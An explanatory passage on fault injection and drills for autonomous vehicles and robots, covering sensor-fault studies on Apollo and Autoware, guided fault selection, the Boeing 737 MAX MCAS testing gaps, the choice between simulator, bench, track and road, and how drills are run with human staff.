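Tian and colleagues injected the faults into Apollo, Baidu's driving software, which combines camera and lidar data. They ran 100 simulated scenarios for each fault and repeated the set ten times. A misaligned camera caused an average of 0.6 safety violations per 100 scenarios, but a tilted lidar caused 95. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to Apollo's reliance on lidar for distances, which the camera cannot replace. A broken camera lens caused 34.2 violations and mist on the lens only 0.2. When the camera image had a reddish tint, Apollo mistook green traffic lights for red, and when it had a yellowish tint, Apollo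 mistook yellow lights for green.

These figures are good for identifying faults that disturb Apollo, but not for judging which faults are dangerous. Tian and colleagues counted a violation if the car hit something, broke a traffic rule, got in another road user's way, or failed to reach a destination that it reached without the fault. A car that detected its tilted lidar and parked safely before reaching its destination would therefore be recorded as committing a violation, though it would pass a drill.

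### Timing and duration

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) sorts faults by persistence. A permanent fault lasts until someone repairs it, a transient one goes away on its own, and an intermittent one comes and goes, like a lidar connection that fails only at certain temperatures.

Brief faults often do no harm because fresh data replaces the bad data. In the tests by Jha and colleagues, none of the randomly chosen single-frame faults caused a hazard. When they forced the throttle to its maximum for 30 frames in a row, about four seconds, the outcome depended on when the fault began. In one run the car sped up, braked to compensate and carried on safely, but in another the fault started when the car had too little room left to stop.

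Triggering a fault in a specific situation makes more sense than triggering it at a set time. "Freeze the camera when a person first comes within 2 m" is a much harder test than "freeze the camera after 30 seconds", because at 30 seconds the robot will usually be alone in an aisle.

The tester should also choose fault durations both shorter and longer than the monitor's threshold. The warehouse robot's monitor takes 0.5 s to detect a frozen camera. If the camera freezes for 0.4 s just as a person comes into view 2.0 m ahead, the monitor does not respond. The robot travels 0.60 m on the old image, another 0.45 m while it detects the person and decides to stop, and 0.75 m while braking. It stops after 1.80 m, so it does not hit the person.

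Now suppose the camera freezes for 0.4 s, delivers one good frame and freezes for another 0.4 s. The good frame resets the monitor, but the robot needs more than one frame to confirm that it has seen a person. The robot travels about 1.2 m before it starts to react, and hits the person at more than 1 m/s. A permanent freeze would have been safer, because the monitor would have caught it.

### Combinations and common causes

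Tian and colleagues' 24 sensor faults can form 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three, not counting variations in timing and severity. Few of these combinations are worth testing, since unrelated faults seldom occur together. The team therefore injected most faults one at a time and combined only those with a shared cause. For example, bright light overexposes the camera and also reduces the lidar's range, so both sensors fail when each is needed as a backup for the other.

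Some of the simulator results were checked on a real car running Apollo, with cardboard boxes in place of people. With a powerful torch shining at the sensors, an average of 92 percent of the selected violations from the simulator happened again. The figure was about 80 percent for a tilted or shifted lidar and 60 percent for a partly covered camera lens.

Other common causes are easy to overlook because they are not parts of the machine. For example, two redundant computers may run software with the same bug, or a technician may fit the wrong bracket to both sensors. An engineer can look for such causes by listing what each backup shares with the system it backs up, including power, cables, software, suppliers and maintenance.

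Hidden failures also justify injecting faults in combination. If a backup brake could have been broken for months without anyone noticing, the relevant drill is to disable it first and then fail the main brake. Failing the main brake with a working backup would show only that the design handles that fault when everything else works.

### Four ways to choose

**Exhaustive testing** is feasible when the list of faults is short. In an afternoon, a team can black out each sensor on a six-sensor robot, one at a time. Testing every fault stops being feasible once timing matters, as in the 615-day example.

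**Random selection** takes little effort to set up, and it is the only one of the four methods that can estimate how common dangerous faults are without trying them all. If *n* random trials produce no hazard, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Jha and colleagues injected 5,000 random faults over several weeks and found no hazards, which would put the rate below about 1 in 1,700 for faults of the kind they sampled. Even at a rate that low, hundreds of the possible faults could be dangerous.

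With **expert rules**, engineers inject faults where they expect trouble. Tsai and Hariri corrupted a simulated car's high-level commands so that it skipped a required checkpoint, entered a restricted zone or took a route it could not finish within its fuel budget. They triggered the faults where the damage would be greatest, such as just before a checkpoint or at the edge of a restricted zone.

Three monitors that check only for driving dangers such as collisions detected none of the faults in 108 runs each, because the car was driving safely towards the wrong outcome. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still succeed detected 59 percent of the faults and raised the success rate from 44 to 73 percent. Rules like these work well for dangers that experts have anticipated but don't cover others.

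**Guided selection** uses a model or the results of earlier runs to choose the next fault. Jha and colleagues' tool, DriveFI, is an early example. It works in four steps:

1. Simulate the drive without faults and record the car's motion and commands at every frame.
2. Calculate the safety margin at each frame, δ = *d*_safe − *d*_stop, where *d*_safe is the distance that the car can travel without hitting anything and *d*_stop is its stopping distance. The car is safe while δ is above zero.
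3. For each frame and each fault, replace the correct value with the corrupted one, predict the car's motion at the next frame and recalculate δ. The prediction comes from a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how each quantity in the driving software depends on the others, which the team trained on simulated runs with and without faults.
4. Keep the faults that turn a positive margin into zero or less, and run only those in the simulator.

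In one example, the car is travelling at 33.5 m/s when another driver changes lanes in front of it, and the margin falls from 20 m to 2 m. DriveFI then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car can no longer stop in time. The same change would be harmless at almost any other moment.

DriveFI chose 561 faults across three drives with the Apollo driving software. In the simulator, 460 (82 percent) caused a hazard, which the team defined as coming within 1 m of an obstacle or leaving the lane. These 460 faults were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 frames, typically when the software had just registered a pedestrian or had just begun to brake. Choosing the faults took less than four hours, and simulating them took about 54 more. Simulating every candidate fault in all three drives would have taken about five years.

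The comparison with random testing somewhat overstates DriveFI's advantage. The 460 hazards are about 1 in 640 of the 295,200 possible faults in the three drives, so 5,000 faults drawn at random from that list should have included about eight hazards. But many of the random runs instead flipped bits in a graphics processor, with different driving software on different routes. Jha and colleagues also simulated only the faults that DriveFI had chosen, so the 82 percent figure shows that its choices were good, but the number of dangerous faults it missed is unknown.

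Tian and colleagues use simulator results to guide their search. They start with four random versions of a fault, such as four patterns of dirt on the lens, and run each one. They keep the versions that bring the car closest to a collision or furthest from its normal path, vary and combine them, and repeat until the best four stop changing. With the same number of trials, random sampling found fewer violations and missed some of the critical camera faults altogether. The team also runs every scenario without the fault and discards it if the car drives badly anyway, so that they don't blame the fault for a crash that would have happened without it.

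Engineers have begun using language models to write fault tests. *FaultGene* (2026) reports that one such system cut the engineering effort per fault type by a factor of 72.

Guided methods are the most efficient way to find dangerous faults, but they find only the kinds of hazard that their score measures. A sensible approach is probably to start with faults from fault trees, service records and past accidents, use guided search to find the timings that make them dangerous, and keep some random trials to look for unexpected hazards.

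### The Boeing 737 MAX

None of this helps if the tester injects the wrong part of the fault. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up at high angles of attack. To counteract this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

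The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing tested what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. In an engineering flight simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser at the speed and for the length of time that MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning beside them, felt the control column become heavier and saw the nose drop.

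Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing the pilots' response, whatever the cause. It therefore did not simulate a failed angle-of-attack sensor, the fault that later set off MCAS on both accident flights. That fault would also have activated the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and displayed warnings that the captain's and first officer's instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes.

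**The assumed response.** Following FAA guidance, Boeing made four assumptions about the pilots:

- They would readily recognise the problem and could counteract it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to reduce the heavier control forces.
- They would follow the emergency procedures that they had memorised.

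Boeing rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and that rating did not require a second sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that Boeing expected pilots to respond within four seconds.

Boeing's tests had cast doubt on that figure. In a simulator session in 2012, one test pilot, working with a colleague, recognised and responded to a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and told the Committee it could find no record of sharing any of them with the FAA.

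Boeing's engineers had also considered the missing fault. In December 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. At a meeting in June 2016, engineers discussed a sensor stuck at a high reading and decided that no redesign was necessary. They wrote in their notes that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react to the failure, setting off extra alarms, and that MCAS was "small in comparison".

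On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor of Lion Air flight 610 read about 20° higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker activated at take-off, and the airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. It did so more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few of these movements, which they countered only partly. All 189 people on board died.

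The previous crew to fly the same aircraft had the same fault and survived. They noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself, and the captain switched off its electric motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again and left it off. The crew worked through three checklists and flew on with manual trim.

On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5°, about 59° above the right one. The crew faced the stick shaker, disagreeing instruments and a general caution alert. They switched off the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. The motor appears from the flight data to have been on again about half a minute before the crash. MCAS moved the stabiliser once more, and all 157 people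 on board died.

None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Boeing had also judged that repeated activations would be no worse than one. When Indonesian investigators tested this in a simulator, the control column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot did not counter.

**The recommendations.** In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA:

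1. Require Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX wherever it had assumed an immediate and correct response from pilots, taking account of every alert that could accompany the failure, and to improve the design, procedures or training where necessary.
2. Require the same for all other large aeroplanes certified in the United States.
3. Tell foreign regulators about the second recommendation and encourage them to consider it.
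4. Develop reliable methods for checking assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
5. Write those methods into the FAA's rules and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions that the guidance allows.
6. Develop design standards for tools that help pilots identify a failure and see what to do first.
7. Require those tools on large aeroplanes.

In *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* (2019), NTSB chairman Sumwalt told the Senate that Indonesia's final accident report repeated all seven of the NTSB's recommendations. He also warned that manufacturers were still using the same assessment process for other aircraft.

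### Injecting the cause as well as the symptom

Boeing's test could show whether pilots who recognise a moving stabiliser are able to stop it, but not whether they would recognise the problem among several alarms that suggested other faults. The sensor failure that caused the movement also set off those alarms, which the test did not reproduce.

Injecting an error instead of its cause, such as supplying an old image instead of breaking the camera, is a valid shortcut when the cause affects the rest of the machine through only one path. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the angle-of-attack sensor fed MCAS, the stick shaker, and the airspeed and altitude calculations. Boeing simulated a fault by moving the stabiliser directly, so it reproduced only the effect through MCAS and missed the others.

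Guided methods can lead to the same mistake much faster. When DriveFI corrupts a value, it leaves everything that does not depend on that value as it was in the fault-free run. A dangerous throttle fault therefore shows that a wrong throttle command would be dangerous at that moment. A real computing fault might corrupt both the throttle and the speed reading, and the software could then fail to compensate.

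Nascimento and colleagues deliberately inject symptoms, changing what the car's perception software reports to its planner without touching the sensors. They use six types of error: missing objects, a blind region, sideways drift in an object's angle, sideways drift along a line, phantom objects, and late reports. In 18,356 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights, 9,661 of them with an injected error, every type except linear drift significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift only reduced the distance to the nearest vehicle.

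Injecting false sensor reports is a reasonable way to learn which ones are dangerous, and it works for any combination of sensors. But it cannot test the car's fault detection, because the sensors themselves are healthy. If the false reports are attributed to a camera, for example, a monitor that checks the camera finds no fault, and any staff supervising the car see none of the warnings a broken camera would produce.

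To avoid Boeing's error, a tester can list everything that uses the faulty part's output and inject the fault before that output branches. If that is impossible, the tester should reproduce all the effects together, with realistic timing, and record any that the test leaves out.

If a tester commands a warehouse robot to drive too fast, the supervisor sees a speeding robot and stops it. If the tester instead makes the wheel sensor read low, the robot speeds up, but the supervisor's screen still shows 1.5 m/s. The robot's estimated position falls behind its real one, which sets off a navigation alarm. The supervisor may well start checking the map while the robot is still going too fast.

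## Choosing where to inject: simulator, test bench, track or road

Testers have to decide where to inject each fault on their list. In a simulator, only the machine's software is real. A test bench adds the computer that runs the software, a closed track adds the rest of the machine, and a public road adds other people, who have not agreed to take part.

| Setting | Cost | Realism | Repeatability | Danger | Faults that belong there |
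|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Mostly computer time | Real software, simulated sensors and physics | High, if testers also save the random numbers | None | Faults likely to end in a crash, and searches over thousands of timings |
| Test bench | Thousands of dollars or more | Real computer and message timing | High, with small timing differences | Almost none | Bit flips, overload, crashed programs, late or altered messages |
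| Closed track | A vehicle, a site and staff | Real weight, tyres, brakes and sensors | Moderate, because weather and surfaces vary | To staff and equipment | Loss of brakes, steering, power or a tyre |
| Public road | A vehicle, trained operators and permission | Everything, including traffic | Low | To the public | Faults that the machine has handled elsewhere and that operators can override at once |

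A sensible rule is to inject each fault in the safest setting that contains everything the fault affects. Testing a bit flip in a graphics chip requires the real chip but not a road. Testing a brake that gives half its force requires real tyres and a real load, so it should be done on a track. Many faults should be tested in several settings in turn, because each setting replaces some of the testers' assumptions with measurements.

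### The simulator

Matos, Durães and Cunha (2025), in *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation*, connected the CARLA driving simulator to Autoware, an open-source driving system. A program called a bridge converts CARLA's sensor readings into messages Autoware can use. The researchers put their fault injector in the bridge so they could corrupt the readings without changing Autoware.

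A simulated van drove a city route with five trigger points: a straight road at the start, a stop sign with another vehicle passing, a right turn, a crossing with a pedestrian stepping out, and a junction where the van had to give way. When the van reached the chosen point, the injector either cut off one sensor's data or added severe noise to it, and the fault lasted until the end of the run. For example, the noise moved each lidar point by 2 to 10 percent of its distance from the van and changed the gyroscope's readings by 5 to 50 percent.

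Matos and colleagues ran each combination once, making 50 runs:

| Sensor | Data cut off | Severe noise |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | 5 completed the route | 5 completed the route |
| Accelerometer | 5 completed the route | 5 completed the route |
| Orientation estimate | 5 completed the route | 5 completed the route |
| Gyroscope (rate of turn) | 5 completed the route | 3 collisions, 1 left its lane or route, 1 ran out of time |
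| Lidar | 5 collisions | 5 ran out of time |

The van completed the route in all 25 further runs with only the noise healthy sensors produce, so the injector itself was not causing the trouble.

Noise was the more dangerous fault for the gyroscope, while loss of data was more dangerous for the lidar. Autoware estimates the van's position mainly by matching lidar scans to a stored map, and uses the gyroscope to follow turns between matches. If the gyroscope stops sending data, Autoware ignores it and the map matching keeps the heading right. If the gyroscope is noisy, Autoware accepts the wrong turning rates and the van swerves. Severe lidar noise brought the van to a halt, but when the lidar stopped sending data, the van kept driving until it hit a vehicle or a pedestrian.

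Matos and colleagues count a run that times out as a safe failure, because the van neither hit anything nor left its lane. This definition is generous, since it would also include a van that stopped in the middle of a junction. A drill would need to record where the van stopped.

The team repeated the gyroscope noise test five more times at each trigger point, and all 25 runs failed. Fourteen ended in collisions, five with the van out of its lane or off its route, and six with the van out of time. At the right turn, the original run had ended with the van out of time, which looked fairly harmless, but the five repeats produced three collisions and two departures from the lane or route. Anyone who had run that test only once would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Testers who want to reproduce a particular crash need to save the random noise as well as the settings.

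The results apply to one configuration of Autoware. The camera did not work in the version that Matos and colleagues used, so the van could detect other road users only with its lidar. A van with working cameras or radar might have survived the loss of its lidar. Satellite positioning mattered little partly because the city route had plenty of buildings for the lidar to match, and it could matter much more on an open highway.

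When a peer reviewer asked for a comparison with real data, Matos and colleagues agreed it was needed but left it for later work. They also acknowledged that their noise was a simplification. Rain, for example, makes real lidar miss some points and misplace others.

Simulation is the right place to start with faults such as the loss of a vehicle's only view of the road, since nobody should cause them with people in front of the vehicle. It is also the only setting where it is practical to test thousands of fault timings.

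### The test bench

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the real computer runs its normal software while a second computer simulates the vehicle and the road. The simulation has to run in real time because one purpose of the test is to check whether the real computer meets its deadlines.

Computers in a car exchange messages over a shared network, usually a controller area network (CAN). In *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection*, Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch use a bench with a real control unit, a CAN connection, and a physical steering wheel and pedals. A speed fault works like this:

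1. The simulator calculates the car's true speed, *h*(*t*).
2. The injection software intercepts the speed signal and replaces it with a false value, *f*(*t*).
3. The control unit receives the false value through its normal connection and sends out commands based on it.
4. The simulator moves the car according to those commands and calculates the next true speed.

The control unit's software stays unchanged, so the test also works when the supplier keeps the code secret. Engineers record a fault-free "golden run" and then compare the faulty run with it.

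Abboush and colleagues define eight faults as formulas. To see how they differ, suppose a car brakes from 20 m/s at 4 m/s², so its true speed after two seconds is 12 m/s.

| Fault | Formula for *f*(*t*) | Example setting | Speed received (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | *g* · *h*(*t*) | *g* = 0.8 | 9.6 |
| Offset | *h*(*t*) + *b* | *b* = 2 m/s | 14 |
| Stuck | *b* | *b* = 20 m/s | 20 |
| Delay | *h*(*t* − *τ*) | *τ* = 0.5 s | 14 |
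| Noise | *h*(*t*) + *n*(*t*) | *n* within ±1 m/s | 11 to 13 |
| Lost messages | *h*(*t*) with probability *p*, otherwise 0 or no value | *p* = 0.9 | 12, 0 or nothing |
| Drift | *h*(*t*) + *d*(*t*) | *d* grows by 0.5 m/s each second | 13 |
| Spike | *h*(*t*) + *s*(*t*) | *s* = 30 m/s for one reading | 42, once |

The offset and the delay produce the same reading at this moment, but once the car stops, the delayed reading falls to zero half a second later, while the offset reading stays at 2 m/s. A monitor that checks whether the speed is zero when the car is parked would catch the offset but miss the delay.

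*ADDT* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test bench for self-driving software that links a simulator to a small computer of the kind used in robots. The simulator sends camera images ten times a second, and the small computer runs the driving software and returns steering and speed commands. Testers can delay images until the software discards them, shift the recorded position of a camera, or flip bits in the processors. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi put the hardware cost below $5,000, compared with more than $50,000 for a test car before insurance, maintenance and safety staff.

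Preparing the tests takes time, so Yuan and Kurdahi trained a language model to write the test programs from a normal driving scene and a description of the fault (its type, start and severity). About 89 percent of the tests compiled and ran on a driving system with separate perception, planning and control, compared with about 55 percent for a language model without the training.

Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that preparing each fault type takes 10 minutes with FaultGene and 12 hours by hand. The effect on a whole test campaign is much smaller, because the tests take as long as before. For 20 fault types and 1,000 runs of 12 minutes each, preparation falls from 240 hours to about 3, but the runs still take 200 hours. The total falls by slightly more than half, from 440 hours to 203. With 10,000 runs, the saving would be only about 11 percent. Both preparation times are assumptions, and the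 comparison leaves out the hand-built tests needed to train the model.

They then checked whether the generated tests gave results similar to those of the earlier ADDT tests. The table shows how often the car completed each manoeuvre when some of its camera images were missing.

| Manoeuvre | ADDT, 1% missing | FaultGene, 1% missing | ADDT, 10% missing | FaultGene, 10% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
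| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% | 92.4% |
| Sharp turn | 100% | 99.6% | 88.8% | 86.2% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 94.8% | 54.6% | 62.3% |

Overtaking was by far the most sensitive manoeuvre in both sets of tests. In both, bit flips did the most harm in the control software, which acts directly on the steering and brakes, and the least in perception. Yuan and Kurdahi aimed to reproduce this kind of pattern rather than the exact percentages.

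Across the three manoeuvres and four rates of missing images, the generated tests were slightly harsher than the originals in 11 of 12 cases. They were more lenient only for overtaking with 10 percent of images missing, which was the most dangerous case. Part of the difference may come from the driving software, since FaultGene's planner is a learned model and ADDT's was a different type. Until someone compares the two on the same software, generated tests are better for deciding what to examine first than for estimating how often a car will fail.

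On a test bench, the camera images are still simulated, and nothing shakes the connectors loose or heats the lidar. Timing results apply only to the computer on the bench, so a team that tests on a cheap substitute has not measured how quickly the production computer detects a fault.

### The closed track

Faults in brakes, steering, power and tyres change how the whole machine moves, and simulators are least reliable when a vehicle is sliding or unevenly loaded. Aurora uses closed tracks for specific, repeatable tests of situations that would be dangerous on public roads or almost never arise there.

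The site must have enough room for the vehicle to stop even if the test goes badly. Aurora's trucks normally cruise at 65 mph, or 29 m/s. A truck that brakes at 3 m/s² from that speed stops in about 140 m. If a fault halves its braking force, it needs about 280 m, and more if the monitor is slow to respond. Testers should therefore start at low speed and compare each stopping distance with the simulator's prediction before going faster.

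To test redundancy, testers have to disable parts of the system. They can switch off the main brake controller while the truck is moving and check that the backup stops the truck, then do the same for steering, power and computing. They should also disconnect anything the main part and its backup share.

Other companies have published little about such tests. Waabi's *From closed course to public roads* (2025) describes a small fleet of self-driving trucks that the company fitted with duplicate power distribution, computing, steering and braking. Waabi also built a system that monitors a truck's health and chooses a fallback when something goes wrong. In October 2025 the trucks completed trips on a closed course near Phoenix with nobody on board, but Waabi reports no injected faults. The trips are good evidence that the trucks can drive without a person on board, but weak evidence that the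 backups work, because a truck can finish a trip without needing them.

Waabi's remote staff can send its trucks only high-level instructions, such as a new route. They do not steer or brake, because the network may be slow or fail. A tester can check that a truck does not depend on them by cutting its network connection on the track and seeing whether it continues or stops safely.

### The public road

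Yu and colleagues rate fault injection on real roads as unsafe or unavailable. Aurora did it anyway, though only after testing its fault management system in simulation and on closed tracks. Aurora's *Capability spotlight* (2022) describes a drill that the company began running on Texas highways in June 2022, with two trained operators in the truck:

1. One operator uses the truck's software to cut off the data from the front centre lidar.
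2. The monitoring software detects that data is missing and traces the problem to that lidar.
3. The fault management system assesses what the truck can still do, rates the loss as a possible critical safety risk and chooses a response.
4. The truck switches on its hazard lights, slows down and looks for a safe place to pull over.
5. When it finds a wide enough shoulder, it steers onto it and stops.
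6. The operator confirms that the truck has completed the response, takes control and drives back onto the highway.

Aurora's trucks performed dozens of these tests a day. Cutting the data suits a public road because it leaves the steering, the brakes and the operators' own view intact, so the operators can take over if the truck responds badly. Unlike a track test, the drill also exposes the truck to ordinary drivers reacting as it slows with its hazard lights on.

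Aurora's published account is weak evidence because it describes a successful run without giving detection times, stopping distances or the number of failed tests. A complete loss of data is also one of the easiest faults to detect. Matos and colleagues' van coped with a silent gyroscope every time but never with a very noisy one, so passing a test with a silent sensor does not show that a vehicle can handle a faulty sensor that keeps transmitting. Aurora's trucks also respond differently to a dirty sensor, first trying to clean it with air and washer fluid and pulling over only if that fails. Testing that response requires dirtying the lens, preferably on a track.

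The system has changed considerably since 2022. According to Aurora's *Capability spotlight: Fault management, part 2*, its trucks became able to merge back into traffic by themselves in December 2022. Aurora's 2025 safety report adds that a truck heading for one of its preferred stopping places continues its trip if the fault clears on the way. If the truck has stopped, a remote assistance specialist must clear it before it sets off again. The report's chapters on testing and fault management give no results from injected faults.

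The trucks now also run without operators, so nobody can put out warning triangles after a stop. Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* reports that since October 2026 American regulators have allowed these trucks to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. A truckers' association had asked what would happen if the lights failed. A drill could answer part of that question by cutting power to the beacons after the truck has parked, so it should continue after the truck stops.

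Aurora reported more than 500,000 driverless miles by October 2026, according to Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?*. At 65 mph, that is about 7,700 hours of driving. A fault that occurs on average once every 10,000 hours would probably have occurred at most once in that time, so the record provides little evidence of how the trucks handle it.

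That will change quickly as the fleet grows. Aurora expects to have 200 driverless trucks in operation by the end of 2026, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. If each drove ten hours a day, the same fault would occur somewhere in the fleet about every five days. It is much better to drill the response before then.

### What a pass proves about the next setting

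A pass in one setting carries over to another only as far as the two are alike. The warehouse robot from the earlier examples stops just short of a person after its camera freezes, but only if its monitor and brakes perform as assumed. In a simulator built on those assumptions, the robot will pass however many times the team runs the test. The bench may show that the real computer is slower when it is busy, and a test floor may show that the brakes are weaker with a full load.

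Failures carry over better, though not perfectly. Most of the simulator violations that Tian and colleagues repeated on a real car happened again. But they started from violations, so the results do not show how often the real car would fail where the simulated one had passed. It is therefore reasonable to treat a simulator failure as real until a better test contradicts it, and a pass as a reason to test in the next setting.

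Comparisons between faults are usually safer to carry over from one test setting to another than failure rates. Matos and colleagues advise reading their results as relative indicators of resilience, and the same manoeuvre was the most sensitive in both sets of bench tests, even where their percentages differed by almost eight points. A team can use simulator results to decide which ten faults to take to the track, but it should not present the simulator's failure rate as the truck's in a safety case.

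Before moving a test to the next setting, the testers should write down what they expect to measure, such as a detection time of 0.5 s and a stopping distance of 140 m. If the truck takes 170 m to stop on the track, it may still have stopped safely, but the simulator's brake model is wrong. The team should correct the model and rerun every earlier test that depended on it, including those that passed.

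New hardware also means returning to earlier test settings. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that Aurora's latest trucks have cheaper hardware designed to last a million miles. A different lidar may fail differently, and a different computer may take longer to detect the failure. The results of the 2022 drills apply only to the old trucks, but the drills are a useful list of tests to repeat on the new ones.

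## Running a drill with people and fleets

The outcome of a machine failure often depends on people, such as the operator at the wheel, the staff who answer a driverless car's requests for help, or the fire crew that finds the car in its way. Drills that include people are harder to run because people can get hurt and may behave differently if they know what is coming. Fleets add difficulty because hundreds of machines may need the same few people at once. This happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut left Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions across the city.

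### The running order

For the warehouse robot whose camera freezes just before a person comes into view 2.0 m ahead, a drill would run as follows:

1. Write down the expected response, which for this robot is to begin braking within 0.6 s and stop within 1.65 m.
2. Record a fault-free baseline. Run the same route several times with a healthy camera, the same load and a foam dummy in place of the person. If the robot hits the dummy in these runs, it isn't ready for the drill.
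3. Brief the safety operator, who holds the stop button. The operator needs to know the fault, when it will start, what a correct response looks like and when to step in without asking anyone.
4. Set the stopping rules, and limit what the drill can harm if they fail.
5. Inject the fault and log the exact time.
6. Restore the robot and repeat a baseline run. A freeze command that somebody forgot to remove is a real fault once the robot returns to work.
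7. Debrief on the same day. Ask people what they saw and did before showing them the log, because the log can change what they remember.

In the fourth step, the operator may be too slow to protect anything. The robot has 0.6 s to start braking, so the operator can't tell that it has failed until then. If the operator takes another 1.0 s to press the button, the robot will have travelled 2.4 m at 1.5 m/s, and it needs another 0.75 m to stop. It stops after 3.15 m, well past the dummy.

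The team therefore has to limit the harm through the drill's setup, using a foam dummy and a barrier that keeps everyone at least 4 m from where the fault begins. It should also run the drill at half speed first. At 0.75 m/s, the same operator would stop the robot after about 1.4 m, before it reached the dummy.

For any machine, the drill also ends if an outsider enters the area, a second, unplanned fault appears, or anyone uses an agreed phrase such as "real emergency". For a fleet, the team can limit the harm by using a few empty vehicles in one district, much as Netflix confines its experiments to a small group of users.

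### Who should know the fault in advance

The people who keep a drill safe should know the fault beforehand, and the people whose response it tests should not. If one person has both roles, the team should move the drill to a simulator or to a track where somebody else can stop the vehicle.

In Aurora's drills on Texas highways, one of the operators in the truck cut off the lidar data. That was sensible for testing the truck, but the drill could not show how a surprised operator would react. Aurora's pilot can take over by turning the wheel or pressing a pedal, and sometimes a co-pilot monitors the system on a laptop. On a track, the co-pilot could inject a fault without telling the pilot which one to expect.

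A fleet drill involves more people, and they need to know different amounts.

| Person | What they know beforehand | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drill leader | Everything | Has to be able to stop the drill |
| Safety operator | The fault and its timing | Has to tell the planned fault from a real one |
| Remote assistance shift manager | That a drill is under way and how to end it | Has to return staff to real work if necessary |
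| Remote assistance staff | That surprise drills happen, but not when | The drill tests their speed and judgement |
| Emergency dispatchers | The time and place | Might otherwise send a real crew |
| Fire crew taking part | That it is an exercise, but not what is wrong with the car | The drill tests whether they can deal with it |

Staff should not be able to recognize the drill in other ways either. If simulated requests appear with the word "test" on the screen, staff may answer them faster or less carefully than real ones.

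### What airline training offers

Airline pilots regularly practise engine failure at take-off in a simulator. The instructor cuts an engine at about V1, the speed beyond which the aircraft can no longer stop safely on the runway. The pilots must continue the take-off, keep the aircraft straight and climb away on the remaining power. A few seconds earlier, the right response would have been to brake. The simulator lets pilots practise the failure at its most difficult moment, and they can fail as often as they need to.

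Crews used to practise many such failures in real aircraft. In 1967 a Delta DC-8 on a training flight crashed near New Orleans during a simulated two-engine-out approach, killing all six people on board and 13 on the ground.

Airlines also run complete simulated flights, known as line-oriented flight training. The crew handles the paperwork, radio calls and flying as on a normal trip, and something goes wrong without warning. The instructor plays air traffic control and other outside parties, and doesn't step in when the crew makes mistakes. Afterwards the instructor helps the crew work out what happened. Mistakes normally don't put the pilots' jobs at risk, which makes it easier to discuss them honestly. Remote assistance staff need the same assurance, or they may hide the errors that the drill is meant to find.

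In a 2013 study, the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and two colleagues tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator on three emergencies from their regular training. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the emergencies came in the familiar way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the emergencies were unexpected. Casner's team concluded that predictable training gives pilots plenty of practice in responding to a problem but little in recognising it. Boeing's simulator tests of the 737 MAX had a similar gap because they left out the alarms that would accompany a real failure.

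Varied practice seems to help people handle surprises. In a 2018 experiment, Annemarie Landman and colleagues had ten pilots practise control problems in an unpredictable order and ten in a predictable one. The unpredictable-order group took longer to identify the failures during practice but did better in a later surprise test. The sample was small, so this is modest evidence.

It is harder to show that such training prevents accidents. In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of crew resource management training, which teaches crews to communicate and share work. They found that crews liked the training, learned from it and changed their behaviour, but they could not establish an effect on safety. Airline accidents are so rare, and airlines change so many things at once, that an effect would be difficult to isolate.

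A robotaxi company should vary the fault and its timing, and run some drills unannounced. Staff who rehearse the same announced scenario every quarter may get better only at that scenario.

### Tabletop exercises and the incident commander

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an incident meet to practice their response without the machine. A facilitator describes what has happened and adds new events, and the participants explain what they would do. The exercise takes an afternoon and puts nobody in danger.

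Aurora regularly practises its incident response plan in tabletop exercises. The plan has four stages: preparation, detection and response, containment and recovery, and a review whose lessons go back into the plan. An incident commander manages each incident and has the authority to direct and approve the other teams' actions. Without one, engineers, lawyers and managers may each wait for somebody else to decide whether to stop the fleet.

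Aurora also has a policy for grounding its test vehicles, and any employee who believes there is an unreasonable safety risk can report it for a possible grounding. A tabletop exercise can test both arrangements with a scenario in which the commander is on a plane with no phone signal.

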